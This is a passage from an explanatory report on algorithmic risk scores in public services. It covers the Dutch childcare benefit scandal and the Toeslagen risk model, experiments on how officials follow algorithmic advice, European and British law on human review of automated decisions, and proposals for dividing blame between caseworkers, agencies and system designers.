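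Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes those accusations to an algorithmic system with racial profiling built into its design. But Amnesty's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a Q&A about the same research, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The more limited claim fits the evidence better, because much of the damage came from the repayment rules and from teams hunting for organized fraud.

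### What reached the official's desk

The tax authority's allowances department, Toeslagen, pays families in advance and checks their details later. Each month it ran its draft awards for childcare and rent allowance through the model before paying them. The model compared each draft with earlier correct and incorrect applications and gave it a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of drafts scored below 0.2, according to *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter to parliament from the state secretary responsible for allowances.

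Officials reviewed the highest-scoring drafts by hand, as many as staffing allowed. For childcare allowance, they reviewed the top 100 each month, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Toeslagen also said that, in principle, it checked every application scoring above 0.8. The tax authority told the regulator that the official "does not know why the system selects a case".

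Suppose a single mother asks for more hours with a childminder 12 kilometers away. Her low income, the distance and the small share of the cost she pays herself all raise her risk score. The official sees only a request for more hours and doesn't know that distance was a factor, so may not think to ask whether the childminder is the mother's sister.

While the official looks into it, the mother keeps her old allowance but doesn't get the increase. A new applicant could wait months for any money. If the official asked for documents and they never arrived, or Toeslagen failed to record them properly, the family could wrongly lose part of its allowance.

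This official could not override a score as an Allegheny screener can, because she did not see one. If she approved the application, nobody could later accuse her of ignoring a score of 0.95, so hiding the score should have limited the blame for a missed error. It could also have stopped her from prejudging the family, as with Allegheny's investigators. But if she found nothing wrong, she couldn't tell whether the application was correct or she had looked in the wrong place.

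The safe response is to check everything, which is hard on honest parents. Suppose an application rests on ten facts, and for each one an honest parent has a 5 percent chance of lacking satisfactory proof. An official who checks only the fact that raised the score will find her proof inadequate 5 percent of the time, while one who checks all ten will find at least one proof inadequate about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

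Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that parents who asked which information was wrong or which document was missing often got no answer. The hidden score explains only part of this, because an official who didn't know why the model had selected a family could still have told the parents which receipt was missing.

Toeslagen later designed a replacement that would show officials why it had selected an application, so that they could tell the applicant. It used fixed signals, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession, instead of learned weights. In September 2021 the department decided to try it on 500 rent allowance applications.

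### What raised a score

Toeslagen staff chose most of the indicators in 2013, and the model learned a weight for each one. For childcare allowance, the indicators included the type of care, the distance from home, the family's income, its existing allowance debts and whether the applicant had a partner. For rent allowance, they included the rent, the size of the home, the other people living there and whether the application was backdated. The department did not score its other allowances, because it could check entitlement to those well enough automatically.

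One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Toeslagen included it partly because a criminal group had been bringing people from Bulgaria to claim allowances and partly because staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. On the May 2018 scorecard for childcare allowance, the indicator could add 8 points or subtract 1. It couldn't produce a high score by itself, and it lost influence as the model received more examples of correct applications from non-Dutch parents. Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

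A foreign parent's entitlement depends on living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that Toeslagen could have used a less intrusive method, and that the nationality indicator was discriminatory because it had no objective justification.

The model gave a Dutch citizen with a second passport the same score as one without, although journalists often blame dual nationality. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021), for example, describes inspectors using second nationalities to decide whom to investigate. Toeslagen did keep records of second nationalities, and its fraud teams looked them up.

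Other indicators also steered reviews towards vulnerable families. The state secretary found that city residents, people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes under €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores. She attributed this partly to low earners receiving the largest allowances, but she could not rule out bias. Toeslagen had regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and what it brought in, but did not properly examine whom the model selected until late 2019, around the time Toeslagen stopped using it.

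### When a small gap cost a year's allowance

Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. For years, Toeslagen reclaimed the whole year's allowance if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this. The court changed its interpretation in October 2019 and allowed repayment in proportion to the shortfall.

A family might have childcare costs of €15,000, receive an allowance of €13,500 and pay the remaining €1,500 itself. Suppose the mother can prove every payment except €200. Under a proportional rule, the allowance would cover 90 percent of the €14,800 she can prove, so she would repay €180. The all-or-nothing rule requires her to repay the full €13,500, which is 75 times as much. If her records have the same gap in three years, she owes €40,500 under that rule.

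A more accurate model would not have solved this problem. Selecting the mother in the example would have been correct, because her records did have a gap. The model also gave particular weight to a small personal contribution, because officials had found more errors in applications from families who paid only a small share of their childcare costs. The allowance covers most of these families' costs, so the model tended to select those who would lose the most if the allowance stopped.

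Toeslagen intended the opposite. It used the model only on advance payments, hoping to catch errors before debts built up. If an official had found the gap after three months, the mother would have owed about €3,400 instead of €13,500. But the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that, under such a strict law, the checks often led to large repayment demands.

### Fraud teams with their own suspects

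A separate team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators, looked for people who organized fraud, often through childcare agencies. It started from tips, such as a report of a childminder's false timesheets, and then gathered data on the agency's customers, including their nationality, or both if they had two. From July 2013, Toeslagen staff also requested monthly counts of applicants by nationality. In one email, an official planned an overview by "ethnicity", but the tax authority later said this should have read "nationality".

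The team sometimes looked up risk scores to add to a tip, but the tax authority said the model did not choose the team's cases. In one well-known case, Toeslagen stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticized Toeslagen's approach as disproportionately harsh.

| | What it did to families | Would a more accurate score have prevented it? |
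|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Selected applications for review, which delayed payments and increases | Yes, when the application was correct |
| Repayment rules | Turned a small unproved amount into a debt for the full year | No, because a correct selection could lead to the same debt |
| Fraud teams | Treated an agency's customers as suspects | No, because their cases began with other signals |

A rough count supports this division. At 100 applications a month, officials would have reviewed about 8,000 childcare applications while the model was in use. The monthly number varied with staffing, but the total is far below the roughly 42,000 parents whom the government has since recognized as victims.

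The systems may still have influenced each other. A news report reposted by the AI Incident Database says that being on the tax authority's fraud blacklist raised a parent's risk score. If so, an unproven suspicion from one office could have sent a family's case for review by an official elsewhere, who would not have known that this was the reason.

### Who was held responsible

In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), which criticized the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal on January 15, 2021, but he also led the next cabinet.

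In 2020 the finance ministry reported its own tax authority to prosecutors over possible discrimination and extortion by officials. The prosecution service declined to open a criminal investigation in January 2021, because the authority was immune as part of the state and prosecutors saw no grounds to suspect individual officials of a crime. In Illinois, by contrast, prosecutors charged the child welfare worker Carlos Acosta.

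The data protection authority issued fines of €2.75 million for the handling of nationality and €3.7 million for the blacklist, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). Both were paid with public money, and together they equal about 0.4 percent of the roughly €1.7 billion in basic compensation implied by the figures below.

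A second parliamentary inquiry found in February 2024 that government failings had crushed people's lives and could do so again unless officials changed how they viewed constitutional rights, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The inquiry too held the government, parliament and the courts responsible.

Some people did have knowledge and authority, so this was not a responsibility gap, even though many institutions were at fault. The deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, warned in a memo that the authority had treated parents in the childminding agency case unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. The reviewing officials had much less information. They saw one application at a time, so they could not have noticed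 whom the model selected most.

The regulator was not well informed either. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that nationality played no part in selecting applicants for checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that its earlier answers had been wrong or incomplete.

### Compensation in 2026

About 69,500 parents applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. By February 2026 the government had assessed all of them. Each recognized victim received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400, according to a report published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. A member of parliament put the number of recognized victims at just over 42,000, in a record published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house.

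Parents who suffered greater losses can claim more, but the process is slow. Four out of five choose a foundation called SGH, which listens to their story and works out the damage. SGH completes about 300 cases a month and needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Sandra Palmen, who wrote the memo, is now the state secretary trying to speed up the process.

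Some parents were apparently compensated for harm they had not suffered. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the newspaper NRC found that the ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. The ministry is not reclaiming the money, at least €600 million. After the scandal, officials probably thought turning away a real victim looked much worse than paying someone who wasn't one. When officials are blamed more for one kind of mistake than the other, they can become too generous as well as too strict.

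The consequences also affected child protection. The government had promised to review the case of every child removed from an affected family, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that it is not doing so for now. According to parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), a Hague court ruling published on November 25, 2026 held the state liable for harm to one victim's children.

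### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Officials can add their own bias to the model's. Although the reviewing officials at Toeslagen could not see the score, they could see the applicant's nationality. An official who wondered why the system had selected an application might have relied on a stereotype to explain the choice.

In a related habit, called selective adherence, people follow a recommendation mainly when it fits what they already believe about a group. Unlike automation bias, it depends on whom the recommendation concerns. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in three Dutch survey experiments in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023).

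Participants made a personnel decision about schoolteachers. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

| | Participants | More likely to follow an algorithm than a human? | More likely to follow advice that fit an ethnic stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
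| Study 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| Study 2 | 904 | No | Yes |
| Study 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, so replacing a human adviser with an algorithm would not have removed the bias.

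People who follow bad advice from a machine as often as bad advice from a colleague will show no difference in the first column of results. The experiments are evidence against the idea that people defer more to algorithms than to colleagues, but they don't show how much people defer to advice in general.

Civil servants did not show the selective pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this study shortly after the childcare scandal and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and algorithmic bias. That is plausible, but they had no group of civil servants from before the scandal for comparison. Civil servants may always have been more careful than the public, or may have known which answer would look bad.

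A modest bias could also have gone undetected. If researchers split 1,345 people into two equal groups, they have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Among 1,000 flagged families from a minority, a bias of 5 percentage points would mean 50 more adverse decisions.

Random assignment lets such experiments isolate the effect of one detail, such as a teacher's ethnic background, which is almost impossible in real case files. But nobody in them loses a job or an allowance, and participants make one choice instead of hundreds, with no backlog and no manager counting their decisions. Participants also see the advice next to the evidence against it, whereas the officials at Toeslagen had no visible advice to weigh. The Dutch scandal made the experiments topical, but their results apply more to a screener in Allegheny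 County than to those officials.

An experiment with Dutch police officers was closer to real work because it used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. *‘Just like I thought’* reports that officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own intuition, much as the Douglas County teams accepted scores that agreed with them. Explaining the recommendations did not change the officers' trust. If benefit officials behave the same way, telling them why a model selected a family would help them check the right document but might not persuade them to accept a correct warning they doubted.

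## European and British law on human review of a score

A model selected which Dutch allowance applications needed checking, but an official decided each one. Agencies often cite such an official's role when someone objects that a computer made the decision. European and British data protection law gives people stronger rights when no human was really involved in a decision, so courts and regulators must decide how much involvement is enough.

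### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A public agency can still automate such a decision if a law authorizes it and protects the people affected, if those people explicitly consent, or if a contract with them makes the decision necessary. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's highest court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke the right.

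The court took that view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The German court that first heard the case saw a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. British councils that buy secret risk scores for housing benefit claims are in the same position as the lender.

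The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that this created a risk of "circumventing" Article 22 (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, and not just the lender, therefore has to comply with Article 22. By analogy, an outside organization that scores families for a child protection agency could have to comply too.

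### Two caseworkers with the same scores

Two hypothetical caseworkers in an EU city, Ana and Eva, each handle 60 high-scoring reports a year. Ana overrides the score and closes 20 of them, while Eva closes one.

In SCHUFA, the court noted that a poor score led lenders to refuse "in almost all cases", according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Eva's record looks similar, since she follows 98 percent of her high scores. A family she investigates could plausibly argue that the score determined the decision.

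Ana is harder to classify, partly because the German version of the ruling uses the word *maßgeblich*, which can be translated as "decisive" or "substantial". The English version has the lender "draw strongly" on the score, while in the summary on Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* the lender's conduct "depends decisively" on it. If Ana investigates two-thirds of high-scoring families and a quarter of the others, she may well draw strongly on the score, but it doesn't decide the outcome. Allegheny County's screeners, who closed about a third of the reports labeled as mandatory screen-ins, would be similarly hard to classify.

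An override rate is only indirect evidence. Eva may have read every file carefully and agreed with the score 59 times, while Ana may have closed 20 reports to reduce her workload. Knowing what each would have done without the score would be more informative. If Eva would have investigated 58 of the same 60 families anyway, the score had little effect on her decisions. The Colorado trials could test this because some teams could not see the score, but most agencies have no such comparison.

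The override rate is also weak evidence about a new caseworker. A caseworker who overrides a third of high scores in the long run still has a 13 percent chance, or (2/3)⁵, of overriding none of her first five. The chance of overriding none drops below 5 percent only once she has handled eight.

An agency that wants to show that people make its decisions has a reason to prefer Ana's record to Eva's. Staff in Allegheny County felt pressure to override less, but a European manager worried about Article 22 might want staff to override more. An informal quota would produce more overrides without making anyone read a file more carefully. It could also lead Eva to look for high-scoring families whose reports she could close.

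If a court did decide that a score was the decision, a child protection agency would find it hard to defend using it. An explanatory passage in the GDPR, which guides judges but does not bind them, states that automated decisions of this kind "should not concern a child". Article 22 itself allows an automated decision to use sensitive data, such as health records and ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the people affected. A score that draws on a parent's mental health or addiction treatment would have to meet one of those conditions.

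### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates human oversight even when a caseworker makes the final decision. Its main duties apply to systems whose uses are listed as "high-risk". The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A public agency that builds its own model can be both.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly. That person must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

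The systems described in earlier sections would have had trouble meeting this standard if it had applied to them. Allegheny's staff could override a score but knew so little about the model that they tried to guess how it behaved. British benefit officers could not lower a claimant's risk category. The Dutch officials never saw the scores, so they could not choose to disregard them.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A caseworker whose manager questions every override has formal authority, but she could cite this article to argue that she lacks it in practice. The article sets no minimum time per case, so an agency that allows 12 minutes for a report could claim to comply, though a caseworker might argue that so little time doesn't give her the necessary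 support.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how human oversight will work and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. The agency then reports the results to the national authority that supervises the market for such systems. The assessment could help a caseworker after a tragedy. If the agency had written that two people would review each high score but she worked alone, the document would show that the agency had broken its own plan.

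### Child protection is not clearly on the list

The high-risk list, Annex III, covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model like the Dutch one fits that description well.

The list in the text adopted in 2024 does not mention child protection. A score that helps decide which families receive a parenting service might count as a test of eligibility, but an unwanted investigation is hard to describe as a service for which a family is eligible. The list does include systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The duties would therefore apply if the police scored children by their risk of abuse, but might not if a child protection agency used the same model to screen reports.

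Some child protection scores could instead fall under the Act's ban on social scoring. The ban covers systems that rate people by their social behavior or personal characteristics and lead to unjustified treatment, or to treatment in an unrelated context. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of an agency that profiles families to find children at risk, using information about the parents' behavior in many contexts, and removes children even over minor lapses such as missed doctors' appointments. A hotline tool that only helps a caseworker choose whom to visit is much milder, so it could avoid the ban without being on the high-risk list. The GDPR would then be the main European constraint on it.

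### The duties start in December 2027

The ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties for uses on the Annex III list were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk duties will now start on December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

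Under the 2024 text, public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, unless a significant design change triggers the duties sooner. A caseworker who uses an older model could therefore wait almost four more years for the legal right to be trained and supported as an overseer.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its courts can take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it. On February 5, 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's behavior or circumstances.

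Eva's decisions could also fail this test, but the consequences would be different. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An agency may now automate a significant decision if it tells the person about the decision and lets her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the change removed people's existing right for every decision that does not use sensitive data.

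The change matters much more for housing benefit than for child protection because of the sensitive-data rule. The Xantura model that some councils used has no known inputs that are legally sensitive data, so a council could automate a decision based on them if it offered the safeguards. Automating a decision based on a child protection score that used health records would still require explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. The new articles contain no special rule for decisions about children.

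LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, warns against token reviews and says a competent person should examine the case properly and in good time. It also points out that human involvement has two roles in data protection law. An official's part in a decision helps determine whether it counts as automated, and human review is one of the safeguards for automated decisions.

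Families and claimants have a legal right to ask for a human to intervene if their caseworker simply accepted the score, but the new articles don't give them that right if the caseworker spent ten minutes on the file and reached the same wrong decision. They may have other ways to appeal. The agency also has a reason to insist that the caseworker's involvement was meaningful, because the safeguards don't apply if it was.

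A caseworker who has to explain why she followed a score of 20, or accepted a 2, has a conflicting interest. If her involvement was meaningful, she made the decision and bears much of the blame if it was wrong. If it wasn't, she can argue that the agency let a computer decide, but only by admitting that she added nothing.

The responsible minister can define what counts as meaningful human involvement without a new Act of Parliament, by making regulations that both houses approve. On March 31, 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office opened a consultation on new guidance. If the regulations treated clicking "confirm" as enough, many claimants would lose the safeguards, and the official who clicked would look more responsible for the decision.

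### English policy on predictive tools for children

For child protection in England, the government has relied on guidance rather than specific legislation. The Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) sets out ten stages for councils, from identifying a problem to retiring the tool, with an ethics check before design begins. It accepts predictive analytics for forecasting future needs if the tool gets robust scrutiny. The guidance is non-statutory, so a council does not break the law merely by departing from it.

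Two years later, the department still had "limited information" on how councils used AI in practice, according to its call for evidence, *AI and Technology in Children's Social Care* (2026). It asked 23 questions, including some on costs, benefits, risks and ethical assessments, but none on how often staff disagreed with a prediction or who was accountable for a wrong one.

Other figures give only a rough idea. In a council survey reported by CYP Now's *AI in children's services*, 85 percent of respondents were using or exploring AI, and 22 percent of those, or about 19 percent of all respondents, used predictive AI. That figure covers every council service, from social care to finance. The industry body techUK describes most current uses in children's social care as low-risk support tasks.

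On November 20, 2026, the government published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, which sets out its current position for children's and adults' services in England. This guidance is also non-statutory, and the government expects to add to it. The accompanying press release, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), concentrates on transcribing conversations, summarizing notes and searching case histories, and does not mention risk scores. It quotes Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, as saying that organizations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use".

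Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) describes discussions with hundreds of staff, commissioned by the Department for Education. Participants considered a "human in the loop" non-negotiable and agreed that professional judgment must remain central. But the term also describes Eva, so it doesn't specify how much she has to do.

In July 2026, before the new guidance came out, the family law barrister Baljinder Bath criticized the government's approach in *Predictive AI in children's social care*, calling for a pause and for stronger legal, evaluative and procedural safeguards on predictive tools. A note from Bath's chambers, 4PB, summarizes the concern that careless use could particularly harm marginalized groups. The criticism is strongest where guidance gives families no remedy. Parents who believe that a score wrongly prompted an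 investigation can't sue a council just for skipping an ethics check that the law doesn't require. They have to rely on data protection, equality or general public law, and they may not know that a score existed.

### Who pays for a breach

Almost all of these duties fall on organizations. The table gives the maximum fines, which regulators rarely impose on public bodies.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Who pays for a breach | What it means for the caseworker |
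|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The agency, and possibly a separate organization that calculates the score | That organization, up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, plus compensation. Each country decides whether to fine public bodies. | Her override record can become evidence about the agency. |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider | The provider, up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | She gets the means to question a score, and has less excuse for not using them. |
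| AI Act, Article 26 | The agency | The agency, up to the same maximum, if its country fines public bodies | She can object if she lacks training, authority or support. |
| AI Act, Article 27 | The agency | The agency, under national rules | She can compare the promised oversight with her actual job. |
| Britain's Articles 22A to 22D | The agency | The agency, up to £17.5 million, plus compensation | If her involvement was meaningful, the decision was not automated. |

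An agency pays any fine with public money, as happened after the Dutch childcare scandal. None of these provisions gives a caseworker immunity if a child is hurt after she overrides a score. They could help her show that the agency also failed, for instance by not training her, but that would not necessarily clear her.

Training can make a social worker's position worse. Once she has attended a course on automation bias, her agency can ask why she still followed a score that the case file contradicted. Researchers have questioned whether people can reliably carry out the oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to enable, so she may fail at it despite the course.

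The most direct duties come from professional regulation. In Scotland, the regulator's leaflet *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026) tells social care workers: "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." In England, Islington Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) applies the national regulator's accountability standard to staff who use AI. A registered social worker who seriously breaches professional standards can lose the right to practice. Housing benefit officers have no equivalent regulator, so they answer mainly to their employer.

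The Scottish leaflet also tells workers to check AI recommendations before acting on them, and to be ready to "identify and challenge biased decisions". A social worker can check whether a score leaves out a family's earlier reports, but only her employer has enough records to test the scores for bias. The leaflet does not say what she should do if her employer never runs that test.

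## Proposals for dividing responsibility between caseworker, agency and designer

It is fair to hold a caseworker responsible for her decisions only if she had a reasonable chance to decide well. A risk score can reduce that chance. The main proposals for reform either try to restore it or shift the blame to someone with more control.

### When it is fair to blame a caseworker

*Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) sets out three conditions for holding a person morally responsible. She must understand the moral significance of what she does, act freely and with control over the decision, and know enough to foresee the consequences. The usual excuses, such as "I had no choice" and "I did not know what was happening", each deny one of these conditions.

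A caseworker who sees a risk score can still understand that a child's safety matters, but the score weakens the other conditions for responsibility. She sees a score of 19 without knowing which records produced it. She controls the decision on one report, but not the choice of records, the predicted outcome or the threshold for a mandatory screen-in. Nobody coerces her in the ordinary sense, but a preselected decision and a manager who counts overrides make it harder to override the score than to follow it. These limits reduce her blame but don't remove it, since ignorance doesn't excuse a caseworker who could have opened the file and didn't bother.

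A score can also give people an excuse they don't deserve. Sattlegger and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an automated process to distance yourself from a questionable decision. A caseworker does this if she says that the computer made her investigate, and an agency does it if it points out that she was free not to investigate.

A responsibility gap arises when nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. Sattlegger and colleagues could not satisfactorily divide the blame for the Dutch childcare scandal among individuals. They worked from published documents, which rarely showed who had done what, so part of this gap may have been missing evidence. They propose settling responsibility before a system goes into use. If a caseworker has a duty to judge families fairly, designers and managers have a duty to make sure that she can.

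A moral crumple zone is a different problem, in which the wrong person is blamed or someone is blamed too much. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, takes the name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the tank they relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but objects that the blame stopped with them.

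The manufacturer was blamed for the Therac-25 accidents of the 1980s, in which a software error caused a radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses. The accidents became widely known almost two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault. Elish expects a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a system's failure, to form when publicity comes before the fault is found. Publicity usually does come first in child welfare, where a child's death makes the news long before anyone has tested the model.

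Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes border police who search passengers flagged by an algorithm. An EU border guard has an average of 12 seconds to assess a traveler. The officers may in theory ignore a flag, but Wagner thinks they almost never do, and they are personally liable for mistakes while the software's developers are not. He calls such decisions "quasi-automated" and lists seven signs of them:

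- too little time for the task
- weak qualifications
- heavy personal liability
- poor support
- a person who must adapt to the system instead of the reverse
- missing information
- little real authority to disagree

Heavy liability is on the list because it suggests that the organization keeps a human in the process to take the blame. Wagner argues that people with little control should not carry much liability, and that those who gain control should accept more.

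By these criteria, a hotline caseworker falls somewhere in the middle. She has minutes instead of seconds to decide, she knows what the caller said, and she can override the score. But she knows little about the model, and the rules often make it harder to disagree with the score than to follow it.

### A score of 19 from an absent father

Suppose a teacher reports that a six-year-old girl has missed eight days of school and comes without a coat. The girl lives with her mother. Her father left four years ago and has no contact with them, but the report lists him as a parent. His jail and addiction records raise the family's risk score to 19. Say this score means a 30 percent chance that the girl will enter foster care within two years, and that the chance would be 6 percent without his records. The caseworker can investigate, or she can close the report if her supervisor approves.

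In one version of the case, the girl is safe. In the other, she is in danger from her mother's new boyfriend, who has no records. The high score is then right by luck, and a caseworker who closes the report because the father is gone is right about the father, but the decision turns out badly.

In the blame calculation from the opening section, the caseworker's decision can depend on what she knows about the risk. On the same assumptions, if she expects five times as much blame for a missed harm as for a needless investigation (r = 5), her threshold for investigating is 17 percent. She therefore investigates if she believes the 30 percent figure and closes the report if she knows about the 6 percent figure. If r is 20, her threshold is just under 5 percent, and she investigates either way.

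### Giving the caseworker reasons, time and training

The least disruptive proposal leaves the decision and the responsibility with the caseworker, but has the agency show her what raised the score, train her to question it and give her more time with each report. European law on high-risk systems takes a similar approach. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* goes further and recommends criteria for the competence, knowledge and even moral character of the people who review automated decisions.

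This would work well for the girl's family. If the screen listed the father's jail record as a main reason for the score of 19, the caseworker could find out with one phone call to the school whether he still sees his daughter, which the designers could not have known.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and found that they assume, without testing it, that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. In the experiments Green cites, explanations often failed to help people use predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Agencies adopt a model because they expect it to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

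Much of this evidence comes from laboratories, courts and police forces, and Green acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many faulty scores. But an error caused by a single misleading fact, such as an absent father, is the easiest kind to explain. If a model gives slightly unfair weights to a hundred facts, a list of its top three reasons will look sensible.

The value of training also depends on who designs it. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2023), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people at three American public agencies. Six were leaders, six were developers or analysts, and four worked on or near the front line. Most of the leaders and developers wanted their agencies to use more AI. They talked about having to "convince" frontline staff, whose doubts they often attributed to media coverage, poor technical knowledge or fear for their jobs. They also stressed that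 the tools would only inform a human decision.

The frontline staff wanted a say in what a model predicts and whether workers may use discretion. One complained that people who called the tool just a button to push didn't understand the work. If leaders treat such objections as misunderstandings, their training could teach caseworkers to accept a score instead of questioning it.

Better information can also leave the caseworker more exposed to blame. If she closes the girl's report and the boyfriend hurts the girl, she can no longer say that she didn't know what the score of 19 meant. If she investigates needlessly, she did so knowing that the score was based on a man who wasn't there. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to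 a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity.

### Making the agency justify the tool first

Green would move the main safeguard from the caseworker to the institution. In the first of two stages, the agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool is. For the rest, whether an algorithm is acceptable would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is.

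| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy tool | People decide, unless rigorous research shows that the tool helps them | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy tool | The tool mainly decides | People decide, unless rigorous research shows that the tool helps them |

Hotline screening needs a lot of discretion, so Green's default would be not to use a score. To justify using one, the agency would have to show by experiment that caseworkers decide better with the tool and can oversee it. Green suggests testing laypeople first, because that is quick and cheap, and then practitioners, still in a laboratory. If the agency adopted the tool, it would continue to monitor how staff use it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

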